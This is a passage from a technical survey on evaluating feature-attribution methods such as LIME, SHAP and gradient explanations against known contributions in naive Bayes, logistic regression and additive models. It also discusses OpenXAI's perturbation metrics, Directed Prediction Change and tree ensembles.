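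A contribution depends on the record, whereas a weight does not. Rahnama and colleagues give the example of a small logistic regression with two on/off features that both have a weight of 0.422. If the first feature is on and the second is off, the contributions are 0.422 and 0. (OpenXAI, the subject of the next section, uses the weights themselves as the ground truth.)

Naive Bayes learns how common each class is and how each feature is distributed within each class. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which class is more probable given the record. The method is "naive" because it assumes that features are independent within a class, so it can multiply their probabilities together. For classes 1 and 0, this gives

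$$\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}\prod_j\frac{p(x_j\mid 1)}{p(x_j\mid 0)}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}+\sum_j\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\log\frac{p(x_j\mid 1)}{p(x_j\mid 0)}$$

The contribution $\lambda_j$ is the feature's log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the feature's value is more typical of class 1 than of class 0. Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class, with mean $\mu_{cj}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{cj}$ for class $c$. Substituting the normal density gives

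$$\lambda_j=\log\frac{\sigma_{0j}}{\sigma_{1j}}+\frac{(x_j-\mu_{0j})^2}{2\sigma_{0j}^2}-\frac{(x_j-\mu_{1j})^2}{2\sigma_{1j}^2}$$

If the two classes have the same standard deviation, the squared terms in $x_j$ cancel and the contribution is a straight line; otherwise it is a curve.

In an example with two equally common classes, feature 1 has a variance of 1 in both classes and a mean of 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, so $\lambda_1=2x_1$. Feature 2 has a mean of 0 in both classes, but its variance is 1 in class 1 and 4 in class 0, so $\lambda_2=\log 2-0.375x_2^2$. For a record with $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=0$, the contributions are 0.80 and 0.69. Feature 2 favours class 1 because the density at 0 is twice as high under the narrower distribution. The log-odds are 1.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 for class 1.

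The model's slope would be a poor substitute for these contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that a feature's gradient can be negative while its contribution is positive. Here, when feature 2 is 1, its contribution is 0.32 but its slope is −0.75.

### The study of 40 datasets

The larger study covered LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance. LIME and Kernel SHAP used 5,000 altered records for each explanation, a number the team chose to get the best average results from them. Local permutation importance used as many altered records as there were training records.

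For every test record, the team ranked the features once by absolute attribution and once by absolute true contribution. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order, and averaged the results over the records in each dataset. They wanted an average above 0.7, and never below 0.5.

For linear regression, LIME and SHAP reached the required level on every dataset. SHAP had the highest average, although permutation importance and LIME each did best on some datasets. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, all three methods reached that level on a few datasets, such as Banknote, Iris and Pima Indians, but many averages were very low. On the Audit dataset, the best results were LIME's 0.075 for logistic regression and SHAP's 0.061 for naive Bayes.

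The Audit results are mean correlations, so they don't show the share of records for which a method ranked the most important features correctly. The team took them to mean that even the best method did so for fewer than 10% of records. But the mean would also be 0.075 if half the records had a correlation of 0.9 and the other half −0.75. Correlations did vary widely within datasets. On Adult, a set of census records, LIME's ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest.

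The results also changed greatly between the two versions of the study. For logistic regression on Audit, Rahnama and colleagues originally reported 0.515 for LIME, 0.511 for SHAP and 0.703 for permutation importance. The formula for the true contributions stayed the same, so the later fall in scores must come from the fitted model, the data preparation or the explanation software's settings.

Permutation importance had the highest average for both classifiers in the first version. In the second, LIME did best on logistic regression and SHAP on naive Bayes, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant on either classifier. The study is therefore weak evidence for preferring one method to another.

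The team looked for properties of the data that might explain the low scores. All three methods were less accurate on both classifiers when the data had more categorical features. Strongly correlated features did not lower accuracy, although earlier work had led the team to expect this. LIME and SHAP scored higher on datasets with more correlated pairs, perhaps because the two classifiers contain no interactions between features. A larger sample did not always help. Accuracy fell sharply on the Donors and Loan datasets when the team increased the number of altered records from 5,000 to 7,000.

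### Why a correct explanation can score badly

SHAP measures each feature against its average effect, but the ground truth in this study does not. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derived the exact Shapley values. Start with a set $S$ of known features and fill in the others from the whole population. The expected log-odds are

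$$v(S)=\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}+\sum_{j\in S}\lambda_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j(X_j)]$$

Revealing feature $m$ moves one term from the second sum to the first, so the change is

$$v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)=\lambda_m(x_m)-\mathbb{E}[\lambda_m(X_m)]$$

This change is the same whichever features are already known. Averaging over all orders therefore leaves it as it is, and the Shapley value is

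$$\phi_m=\lambda_m(x_m)-\mathbb{E}[\lambda_m(X_m)]$$

In the two-feature example, the average of $\lambda_1=2x_1$ is 0, so SHAP gives feature 1 the same 0.80 as the formula. For feature 2, the average of $x_2^2$ over both classes is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so the average contribution is 0.69 − 0.375 × 2.5 = −0.24. SHAP subtracts this average from feature 2's contribution, which gives a value of 0.94.

Feature 1 therefore ranks higher under the formula (0.80 against 0.69), and feature 2 ranks higher under SHAP (0.94 against 0.80). The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible result, even though the SHAP values are correct. The formula measures the evidence that feature 2 gives for class 1, while SHAP measures how much more evidence it gives in this record than in an average one. Cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the two attributions and not their order, would be 0.99.

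*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) proves that the two attributions differ only by a fixed shift for each feature, so they agree exactly on differences between people. If another person has a value of 2 for feature 2, the formula gives −0.81 and SHAP gives −0.56, both 1.5 lower than for the first person. Someone who compares applicants one feature at a time can therefore use either attribution. But the 40-dataset study ranked the features within each record, where the shifts matter because they differ between features.

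Lemaire and colleagues define $v(S)$ as an average conditional on the known features, but their calculation uses population averages. The two agree only when the features are independent, and naive Bayes assumes independence only within each class. In the example, learning that feature 1 is 0.4 makes class 1 more probable, which changes the distribution of feature 2. Conditioning on the known features throughout would give Shapley values of 0.57 and 1.16.

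### How much the shift explains

The shift cannot account for every low score. The team standardised the numerical features to have an average of 0, so in linear and logistic regression their average contribution $w_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ is also 0, and exact SHAP values equal the contributions. This fits the good results on linear regression, but wherever SHAP misranked numerical features in logistic regression, the cause must be something else.

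Categorical features are different because the team turned each category into a column of zeros and ones, whose average is not 0. In the small logistic regression with two on/off features, each on half the time, a record with the first on and the second off has contributions of 0.422 and 0. SHAP gives 0.211 and −0.211, since having the second feature off lowers the log-odds compared with the average. This difference may partly explain why accuracy fell as the number of categorical features grew.

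The same example shows that the ground truth for logistic regression depends partly on how the analyst codes the features. If the analyst codes "off" as −1 instead of 0, a model with weights of 0.211 and a larger intercept makes exactly the same predictions as before, but its contributions are now 0.211 and −0.211. The SHAP values do not change. This casts doubt on Rahnama and colleagues' defence of the ground truth as the "only" decomposition that the model uses to generate its log-odds.

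The choice of scaling affects the results. The table gives average rank correlations from the 20-dataset version. Standardising subtracts the mean, min-max scaling maps each feature onto the range from 0 to 1, and robust scaling usually subtracts the median.

| Model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standardised | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
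| Logistic regression | Min-max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression | Robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes | Standardised | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | Min-max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes | Robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

Rahnama and colleagues found that scaling hardly affected the classifiers' predictive performance, but did not explain why it affected the explanations of only one type of model. The formulas suggest that this is because moving a feature's zero point changes $w_jx_j$ but not a log-likelihood ratio. Rescaling a feature stretches its distribution in both classes by the same factor, so naive Bayes has the same ground truth under all three scalings. For logistic regression, min-max scaling gives every feature a nonzero average. Permutation importance subtracts this average, but the ground truth does not.

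SHAP's results do not fit this account, since its average hardly moved under min-max scaling. There is a further puzzle. In an additive model, replacing feature $j$ with every value in the training data changes the log-odds by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j(X_j)]-\lambda_j(x_j)=-\phi_j$$

Permutation importance is thus the exact SHAP value with the opposite sign if both methods use the same reference records. The study ranked absolute values, so the two methods should have had identical scores. Their scores differed, which suggests differences in the reference records or in how the software estimated the SHAP values.

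### Adding the average back

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, corrected for these differences before making comparisons. They added the average contribution back to each SHAP value. LIME fits its weights to standardised features, so they converted the weights to the original units and multiplied them by the feature values. They argue that neither method's output should be compared directly with a linear model's coefficients.

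The models tested were generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves, and neural networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks. Each curve or smaller network uses one feature or a small group of them. The data covered house prices in Boston, reoffending (COMPAS), credit applications (FICO) and small images of handwritten digits (MNIST). Besides LIME and SHAP, the table includes partial dependence, which averages the model's output over the other features, and MAPLE, which uses a tree ensemble to choose and weight the records for a local linear model. The figures are average cosine distances between the explanations and the true contributions, where 0 means the proportions are exactly right.

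| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Additive curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
| Boston | Additive network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Additive network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO | Additive curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO | Additive network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
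| MNIST | Additive image network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

With the average restored, SHAP is almost perfect on the tabular data. This is strong evidence that Kernel SHAP can recover the terms of an additive model, and that its low scores in the other study are not inherent to the method. Settings may also matter, since Carmichael and Scheirer switched off a penalty in the SHAP software that would have dropped far too many features.

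LIME's errors are harder to excuse as a difference in reference point, but they arise partly because LIME measures a local slope. In the naive Bayes example, the curve for feature 2 is flat at 0, so a straight line fitted close to that point gives the feature a weight of about 0. Multiplying that weight by the feature's value also gives 0, and the feature's contribution of 0.69 ends up in the intercept.

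Some of the models contained interactions, which complicate the comparison. If a model multiplies two features together, its formula gives only their joint contribution, so Carmichael and Scheirer compared that contribution with the sum of the two attributions. This is fair to the explanation methods, but it cannot detect whether a method has divided the credit sensibly between the two features. In a network where every feature interacts with every other, all the features would form a single group, and the comparison would be uninformative.

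They also generated 2,000 artificial formulas with varying numbers of features and interactions. Every method's error grew as the formulas became larger and had more interactions, although SHAP remained the most accurate. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, mostly simpler ones, compared with 91% for SHAP.

Carmichael and Scheirer found that explanations whose attributions added up to an accurate prediction did not necessarily give the right amount to each feature, which was also true of explanations with high local fidelity.

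### Removing a feature exactly

Naive Bayes allows an evaluator to remove a feature without inventing a replacement value. The model contains a probability distribution for every feature, so it is possible to integrate over all the values that the feature could have taken:

$$\int P(c)\prod_j p(x_j\mid c)\,dx_m=P(c)\prod_{j\neq m}p(x_j\mid c)$$

The integral of $p(x_m\mid c)$ is 1, so integrating out the feature removes its factor and leaves the others unchanged, and the log-odds fall by exactly $\lambda_m$. In the example, integrating out feature 2 takes the log-odds from 1.49 to 0.80 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.69. Training a new Gaussian naive Bayes model without feature 2 would give the same result, because the method estimates each feature's distributions separately.

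Lemaire and colleagues show the equivalent result for features divided into intervals, with a sum in place of the integral. The contribution in this case has an older name, the weight of evidence. They explain that it differs from the Shapley value because removing the feature averages probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas the Shapley calculation averages the logarithms.

Logistic regression has no such removal rule because it does not model how the features are distributed. An evaluator has to supply a distribution or a replacement value.

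The usual replacement value for a feature in tabular data is its mean, which gives another result for naive Bayes. Both features in the example have a mean of 0. Replacing feature 1 with its mean lowers the log-odds by 0.80, but feature 2 is already at its mean, so replacing it does not change the log-odds.

| Removal rule | Fall when feature 1 goes | Fall when feature 2 goes | Attribution it matches |
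|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate the feature out | 0.80 | 0.69 | Contributions in the formula |
| Average the log-odds over the population | 0.80 | 0.94 | SHAP |
| Replace with the mean | 0.80 | 0 | Neither |

Comprehensiveness, the fall in the score after removing the selected features, can therefore be higher for either ranking. When only each attribution's top feature is removed, comprehensiveness is higher for the formula's contributions under integration (0.80 against 0.69) and higher for SHAP under population averaging (0.94 against 0.80). Mean replacement also ranks feature 1 higher, but for the wrong reason, because it treats feature 2 as irrelevant.

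Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, criticises mean replacement because it automatically gives a score of zero to any feature at its average. The objection is weaker for his example, a logistic regression. If the features are standardised, $w_jx_j$, the ground truth he prefers, is also zero for a feature at its average. The objection is more serious for naive Bayes, where an average value can be strong evidence for a class.

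The last part of the 40-dataset study compared rank correlations with perturbation scores. The team replaced a growing share of the top-ranked features with their averages and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in probability. They repeated the test with the lowest-ranked features, where a small change is better. For logistic regression, permutation importance did best on both tests, although LIME had the highest average correlation with the true contributions. For linear regression on the Delta A dataset, LIME ranked the features most accurately, but SHAP and permutation importance had better perturbation scores. For naive Bayes on four datasets, including Iris and Loan, the methods had equal perturbation scores but different correlations.

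The team concluded that the explanations with the best deletion scores are not necessarily the most accurate. This describes the results correctly, but the two tests sometimes agreed. In the 20-dataset version, the deletion test with the top five features replaced and the rank correlations both put the three methods in the same order for logistic regression, and both put permutation importance first for naive Bayes. The tests also used different scales and reference points, so a disagreement between them does not prove that deletion scores are wrong. For the classifiers, the attributions explained log-odds while the deletion test measured probability, and mean replacement does not recover the contributions of naive Bayes.

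### The blame problem

Rahnama calls it the "blame problem" when an explanation scores badly and the evaluator cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. In his example, an image network identifies a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and LIME marks the bird's body as important. The evaluator blanks out the body, but the network still predicts a bird. This would usually be taken to mean that LIME marked the wrong region, but Rahnama argues that LIME's explanation may have been correct and that the network's prediction for the damaged image was unreliable.

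A reasonable reply is that faithfulness concerns what the model does, including its mistakes, so a network that recognises the bird without its body may not need the body. This reply is less convincing if the blanked-out picture is unlike anything in the training data, because the network's answer may then be weak evidence of how it handled the original photograph.

Rahnama finds the same ambiguity in several other tests:

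- If an evaluator retrains the model after removing features, the new model may work differently from the one that needed explaining.
- If an evaluator generates artificial data from a known formula, the model may not have learned that formula.
- If an evaluator scrambles a network's parameters and expects the explanation to change, the scrambled network may still contain useful information.
- If people judge the explanations, they may solve the task in a different way from the model.

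He considers ground truth from interpretable models the only approach that avoids the problem, because the evaluator reads the contributions from the same model that the method has to explain. This rules out the model as the source of the error, but the naive Bayes example shows that the explanation and the ground truth may still disagree because they use different reference points. The SHAP values in that example were correct despite a correlation of −1 with the ground truth. Before blaming the method, an evaluator needs to check that both attributions use the same reference point, as Carmichael and Scheirer did by adding the average back.

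Rahnama also acknowledges that researchers developed these methods for models that people cannot interpret, so success on an interpretable model does not guarantee success on those. Rahnama and colleagues agree and present their test as a way to reject poor methods early, because they think a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to work on a complex one.

That argument holds only when the method has actually failed. If a method ranks features differently because it measures them against an average, its low score on naive Bayes is no reason to expect errors on a neural network. LIME's difficulty with curved contributions is more worrying, because complex models are usually curved too.

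Success on an additive model is limited evidence that SHAP is faithful on a tree ensemble or a neural network. In an additive model, revealing a feature changes the expected score by the same amount whatever else is known, so adding the features in any single order gives the same SHAP values as averaging over all orders. The test therefore never checks how SHAP divides credit between features that act together, which is the main difficulty in explaining those other models.

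## Logistic regression and neural networks in OpenXAI

OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022, supplies a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset and runs the same explanation methods on both. On the logistic regression, an evaluator can check whether PGI, the average change in output when noise is added to the top-ranked features, agrees with the known weights. The evaluator can then check whether PGI ranks the methods in the same order on the neural network, where the correct explanation is unknown.

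### The benchmark

OpenXAI has eight tabular datasets, ranging from 768 to 102,209 records. One is synthetic, and the others cover credit, income, bail decisions, diabetes and heart disease. HELOC contains 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 features, and the models predict whether the applicant will repay. Adult Income contains 45,222 census records, each with 13 features, and the models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

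Each neural network has two hidden layers of 100 units. On most of the real datasets, the network is only slightly more accurate than the logistic regression (73.9% against 72.4% on HELOC, and 84.6% against 83.3% on Adult). On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, it is less accurate (61.5% against 64.0%). The networks may have learned something close to a linear model. If so, it would not be surprising for results to hold for both kinds of model.

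The explanation methods are LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, with a random ranking for comparison. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from a reference value. OpenXAI omits this step, so its version returns the average gradient.

To compute PGI, Agarwal and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, then add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the top $k$ features. They flip discrete features to another value with probability $0.1\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.08$, the average size of the noise on a continuous feature. They average the absolute change in predicted probability over 100 noisy copies of each input, repeat this for every $k$ and take the area under the resulting curve. PGU uses the same procedure with noise on the remaining features.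 The published scores are averages over up to 1,000 test records.

A random ranking scores well above zero on PGI, partly because the curve includes large values of $k$. When $k$ equals the number of features, noise is added to all of them, so every ranking gets the same result.

### Why the network has no known weights

A logistic regression has one weight per feature, and OpenXAI uses these weights as the ground truth. Six metrics compare an explanation with the weights. One is feature agreement, which is the share of top-ranked features that the two have in common, and another is the rank correlation over all features.

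In the network, each feature feeds into 100 hidden units and then into 100 more, and the input determines which units are active, so no single parameter represents a feature's effect. An evaluator could use the gradient of the output at each input as the ground truth, but then the gradient method would be correct by definition.

The same circularity affects the logistic regression. The slope of its probability $p$ is

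$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}=p(1-p)\,w_j$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks features as the weights do. SmoothGrad and OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients average this gradient over several points, which changes only the common factor. The perfect scores of these methods therefore follow from algebra and would be the same on any dataset. Gradient × Input instead ranks features by $w_jx_j$, the contributions discussed in the previous section.

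The synthetic dataset is another possible source of ground truth. It consists of well-separated clusters with independent features, and the generating formula determines which features matter in each cluster. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the most accurate possible model must rely on those features. Their network classifies 90.3% of the synthetic test records correctly, but it is unclear whether that is the highest accuracy possible. They test the faithfulness of its explanations only with PGI and PGU.

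### Results on HELOC and Adult

The table gives the rank correlation with the known weights for the logistic regressions (LR), and PGI for both types of model. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | HELOC, LR: correlation | HELOC, LR: PGI | HELOC, network: PGI | Adult, LR: correlation | Adult, LR: PGI | Adult, network: PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.230 |
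| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.233 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.876 | 0.126 | 0.230 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.319 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.069 |

On the logistic regressions, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME do well whether judged by PGI or against the known weights, while Gradient × Input and SHAP are not far above random on either measure.

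The two measures can differ within the leading group. On Adult, LIME has the highest PGI even though its ranking departs from the weights. One possible cause is that OpenXAI uses different noise for discrete features. Suppose a model adds up two continuous features and one binary feature, each with a weight of 1. Perturbing any one of them changes the output by 0.08 on average. Perturbing both continuous features changes it by 0.113, but perturbing one continuous feature and the binary one changes it by 0.153, because two small changes often partly cancel, while flipping the binary feature causes a change too large for a small one to cancel. PGI is therefore higher for a ranking that places the binary feature first or second, although all three weights are equal.

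On German Credit, PGI does not distinguish between explanations that differ widely in how closely they match the logistic regression's weights. The gradient, Gradient × Input and SHAP all have a PGI of 0.026, but their rank correlations with the weights are 1.000, 0.122 and −0.001, respectively.

The division between the two groups also appears on the HELOC and Adult networks. The gradient has a higher PGI than SHAP on the networks for seven of the eight datasets. German Credit is again the exception, with 0.063 for SHAP, 0.065 for Gradient × Input and 0.056 for both the gradient and LIME. The order is also less stable on the diabetes data, where Gradient × Input is close to random on the logistic regression (0.015 against 0.013) but close to the gradient on the network (0.070 against 0.074).

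The sizes of the scores are not directly comparable between the two models. On Adult, the gradient's PGI rises from 0.124 on the logistic regression to 0.230 on the network, but the random ranking's PGI also rises, from 0.043 to 0.069, because the network's probabilities change more when its inputs change. Dividing the gradient's score by the random score gives 2.9 for the logistic regression and 3.3 for the network, a much smaller difference. On HELOC, both ratios are about 1.9.

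### Are weights the right ground truth?

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* objects to scoring local explanations against a model's weights, because a local explanation should depend on the input and the weights are the same for every input. This scoring favors methods that return the same global explanation each time.

Suppose a lender's model computes the log-odds of default as $2a+b$, where $a$ measures missed payments and $b$ measures debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant has few missed payments ($a=0.1$) and a lot of debt ($b=0.9$). Missed payments rank first by weight, 2 to 1, but debt ranks first by contribution to the log-odds, 0.9 to 0.2. Most people who asked why this applicant looked risky would expect to hear about the debt.

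The weights do, however, correctly describe the model's sensitivity to each feature. If both features rise by 0.1, the extra missed payments add 0.2 to the log-odds and the extra debt adds 0.1. These effects are the same for every applicant, so an explanation of sensitivity should always rank the features in the same order. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the gradient as a well-established correct explanation of a linear model. It distinguishes "local" methods, which describe what happens when a feature changes slightly, from "baseline-oriented" methods such as SHAP, which compare the input with a reference.

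Both rankings are right, but they describe different things. This fits Shanklin and colleagues' argument that the choice of test depends on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. The reply justifies using the weights, but not calling the comparison "ground-truth faithfulness", as OpenXAI does. Gradient × Input reproduces the contributions of a logistic regression exactly, apart from a common factor, yet gets a correlation of only 0.291 on HELOC. That score shows that contributions are a poor guide to sensitivity, but it isn't evidence that the method misdescribes the model.

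*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* also points out that the agreement metrics fail to distinguish very different models. With two features, an explanation that ranks the first higher and gives both a positive sign gets a perfect score whether the model's weights are (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98). This is a fair criticism of metrics that use only ranks and signs. Cosine similarity would distinguish the two models while still using the weights as ground truth.

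### Why small noise favours gradients

The same paper argues that PGI inherently favours gradients, because any test based on a neighbourhood of the input has an optimal explanation. Its general argument covers metrics that compare predicted and actual changes in output. PGI uses only the explanation's ranking of features, but a first-order expansion leads to the same conclusion.

Let $g_j$ be the slope of the model score for feature $j$, and add independent noise $\varepsilon_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features in $S_k$. If the noise is small, the model is nearly linear over the range it covers:

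$$s(x+\varepsilon)-s(x)\approx\sum_{j\in S_k}g_j\varepsilon_j$$

A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, here with variance $\sigma^2\sum_{j\in S_k} g_j^2$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S_k}g_j^2}$$

For any smooth model and small enough noise, choosing the $k$ features with the steepest slopes gives the highest possible PGI. Ranking features by absolute gradient therefore maximizes PGI for every $k$.

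The formula for PGU is the same except that the sum covers the features outside $S_k$. For a given input and $k$, the two are therefore linked:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k^2+\mathrm{PGU}_k^2\approx\frac{2\sigma^2}{\pi}\sum_j g_j^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the explanation, so any change to the explanation that raises PGI also lowers PGU. A good result on both is therefore hardly stronger evidence than a good result on one.

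OpenXAI's settings extend the advantage to LIME and SmoothGrad. Both sample around the input with noise of standard deviation 0.1, exactly as PGI does. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over this noise. LIME fits a line to the outputs and, without its distance weights and its penalty on large coefficients, would converge on the same numbers, because for normal noise

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_j\,s(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

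The left side is the coefficient of the fitted line and the right side is the SmoothGrad attribution. This explains why the two methods have nearly identical PGI scores in the table. SHAP replaces whole feature values, so it measures something that PGI does not.

The gradient's top score on PGI is not a problem for someone who wants to know about small changes, but it cannot support a general claim that gradient explanations are more faithful than SHAP. PGI is more informative when the best ranking is not known in advance, such as when an analyst is choosing LIME's settings for a model whose gradients are unavailable. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) computes a squared version of PGI exactly for tree ensembles, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere.

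Small noise can also make PGI effectively zero for a feature that matters. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* describes a model that returns 1 if the first of two features is positive and 0 otherwise, so the second feature has no effect. At the point (2, 2), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to fall twenty standard deviations from its mean to change the output, so PGI is effectively zero for both features. Wider noise reveals the difference between them, but it also produces more points unlike the data.

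### Directed Prediction Change

PGI and infidelity both rely on random samples. In the linear approximation, 100 noisy copies give a standard error of about 8% for one input and one value of $k$. Averaging over 1,000 records makes this error negligible for a benchmark, but it matters to someone evaluating a single explanation.

Iselborn and colleagues developed the Directed Prediction Change (DPC), a test without random sampling. They started from the deletion test, replacing features with their means. On linear models, the deletion test rated the gradient only slightly above random attributions, because replacing a feature with its mean can either raise or lower the feature's value. If a feature with a weight of 2 is 0.5 below its mean, replacing it raises the log-odds by 1, which worsens the score of an explanation that correctly gave the feature a large positive slope.

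DPC corrects the sign. If step $t$ replaces feature $i$ with its mean $\mu_i$, and $x_t$ is the input after that step, then

$$\mathrm{DPC}_t=\mathrm{sign}(\phi_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i-\mu_i)\,\big[s(x_t)-s(x_{t-1})\big]$$

In the example, the attribution is positive and the feature is below its mean, so the rise of 1 is counted as −1. A feature 0.5 above its mean would also give −1, and both results count in the explanation's favour. Iselborn and colleagues run the test from the most important feature down and from the least important up. They then score the area between the two curves, giving more weight to the early steps.

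DPC does not correct for how far each feature moves. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and the features are 0.1 and 2 above their means. Replacing each feature with its mean lowers the score by 0.2 and 2 respectively. An attribution that ranks the second feature first will do better on DPC than the gradient, although the model is less sensitive to that feature.

The experiments used HELOC and a set of skin-lesion photographs, with a linear model and a neural network for each. Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 combinations of method, settings and model, more than 4,500 of which were versions of LIME. The gradient scored well above the other methods on DPC for the linear models, but the methods' scores overlapped more for the networks.

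For the photographs, DPC needed 40 runs of the network per explanation, whereas infidelity needed 640 for a reliable estimate. Using DPC instead of infidelity cut the median computing time from 5,714 to 577 seconds, a factor of 9.9, and the mean by a factor of 8.3.

To test whether DPC and infidelity with small noise measure the same thing, they correlated the two across settings. Low infidelity and high DPC are good, so the metrics agree when their correlation is negative.

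| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| HELOC, network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

For LIME on the HELOC network, the correlation is strong but has the wrong sign, so settings that scored well on one metric generally scored badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues suspect that the problem lies with infidelity. Many of its values were almost identical, and its worst scores went to settings that had shrunk every attribution to nearly zero, while DPC rated some misleading explanations even lower. They regard this as support for DPC, but that assumes DPC was right, and the disagreement occurred on a tabular neural network, the kind of model for which OpenXAI has no other check. They did not compare DPC with PGI. They also acknowledge that DPC works less well on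 images, where each step replaces many pixels and the altered pictures may be unlike the training data.

### OpenXAI today

OpenXAI's *quick start* shows how to load a trained network, explain its predictions and compute a metric in a few lines of code. The built-in datasets are all tabular, and the built-in models are logistic regressions and neural networks. Eight metrics measure faithfulness and three measure stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Users can add their own data, models and methods. The noise level is worth checking first, because the software's general default is a standard deviation of 0.05 while the published PGI scores use 0.1, and halving the noise roughly halves PGI under the formula above.

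*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* reran the benchmark on German Credit, COMPAS, Adult and HELOC, and found that the random ranking scored particularly well on PGI and PGU. This is hard to reconcile with the original tables, in which the random ranking has the lowest PGI on 15 of the 16 models. The paper's explanation is that PGI depends on the width of the noise, but a difference in settings or code could also be responsible. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), a survey of 17 toolkits by Le, Nauta and colleagues, found that evaluation results were not comparable across toolkits.

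The rerun also tested a replacement called AXE, which alters no inputs. For each explanation, AXE takes the top-ranked features, finds the real records most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the explained input. In the two-feature example above, AXE gives a score of about 1 for the feature the model uses and 0.5 for the one it ignores. AXE is weaker when features are correlated. If the ignored feature closely tracked the one the model uses, records matched on either feature would have the same predictions, and an explanation that named the wrong feature would also score close to 1.

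## Tree ensembles

A decision tree is a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold. An input follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's output. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs, whereas gradient boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up the outputs of all the trees.

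A tree ensemble's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. On a smooth model, PGI with small noise is highest for the features with the steepest slopes, as the last section showed, and this favors gradient methods. They lose that advantage on a tree ensemble, which has no slopes to rank, but PGI now depends heavily on how far the noise moves the features.

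### Flat regions and the size of the noise

Suppose a tree has one split and returns 0 if its only feature is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The input is 0.4, so the noise has to exceed 0.1 to change the output. With a standard deviation of 0.01 this almost never happens. With 0.1 the probability is 0.16, and with 1 it is 0.46. Each change in the output has size 1, so PGI equals these probabilities. The feature can therefore look irrelevant or important depending on the standard deviation of the noise, which is not part of the model.

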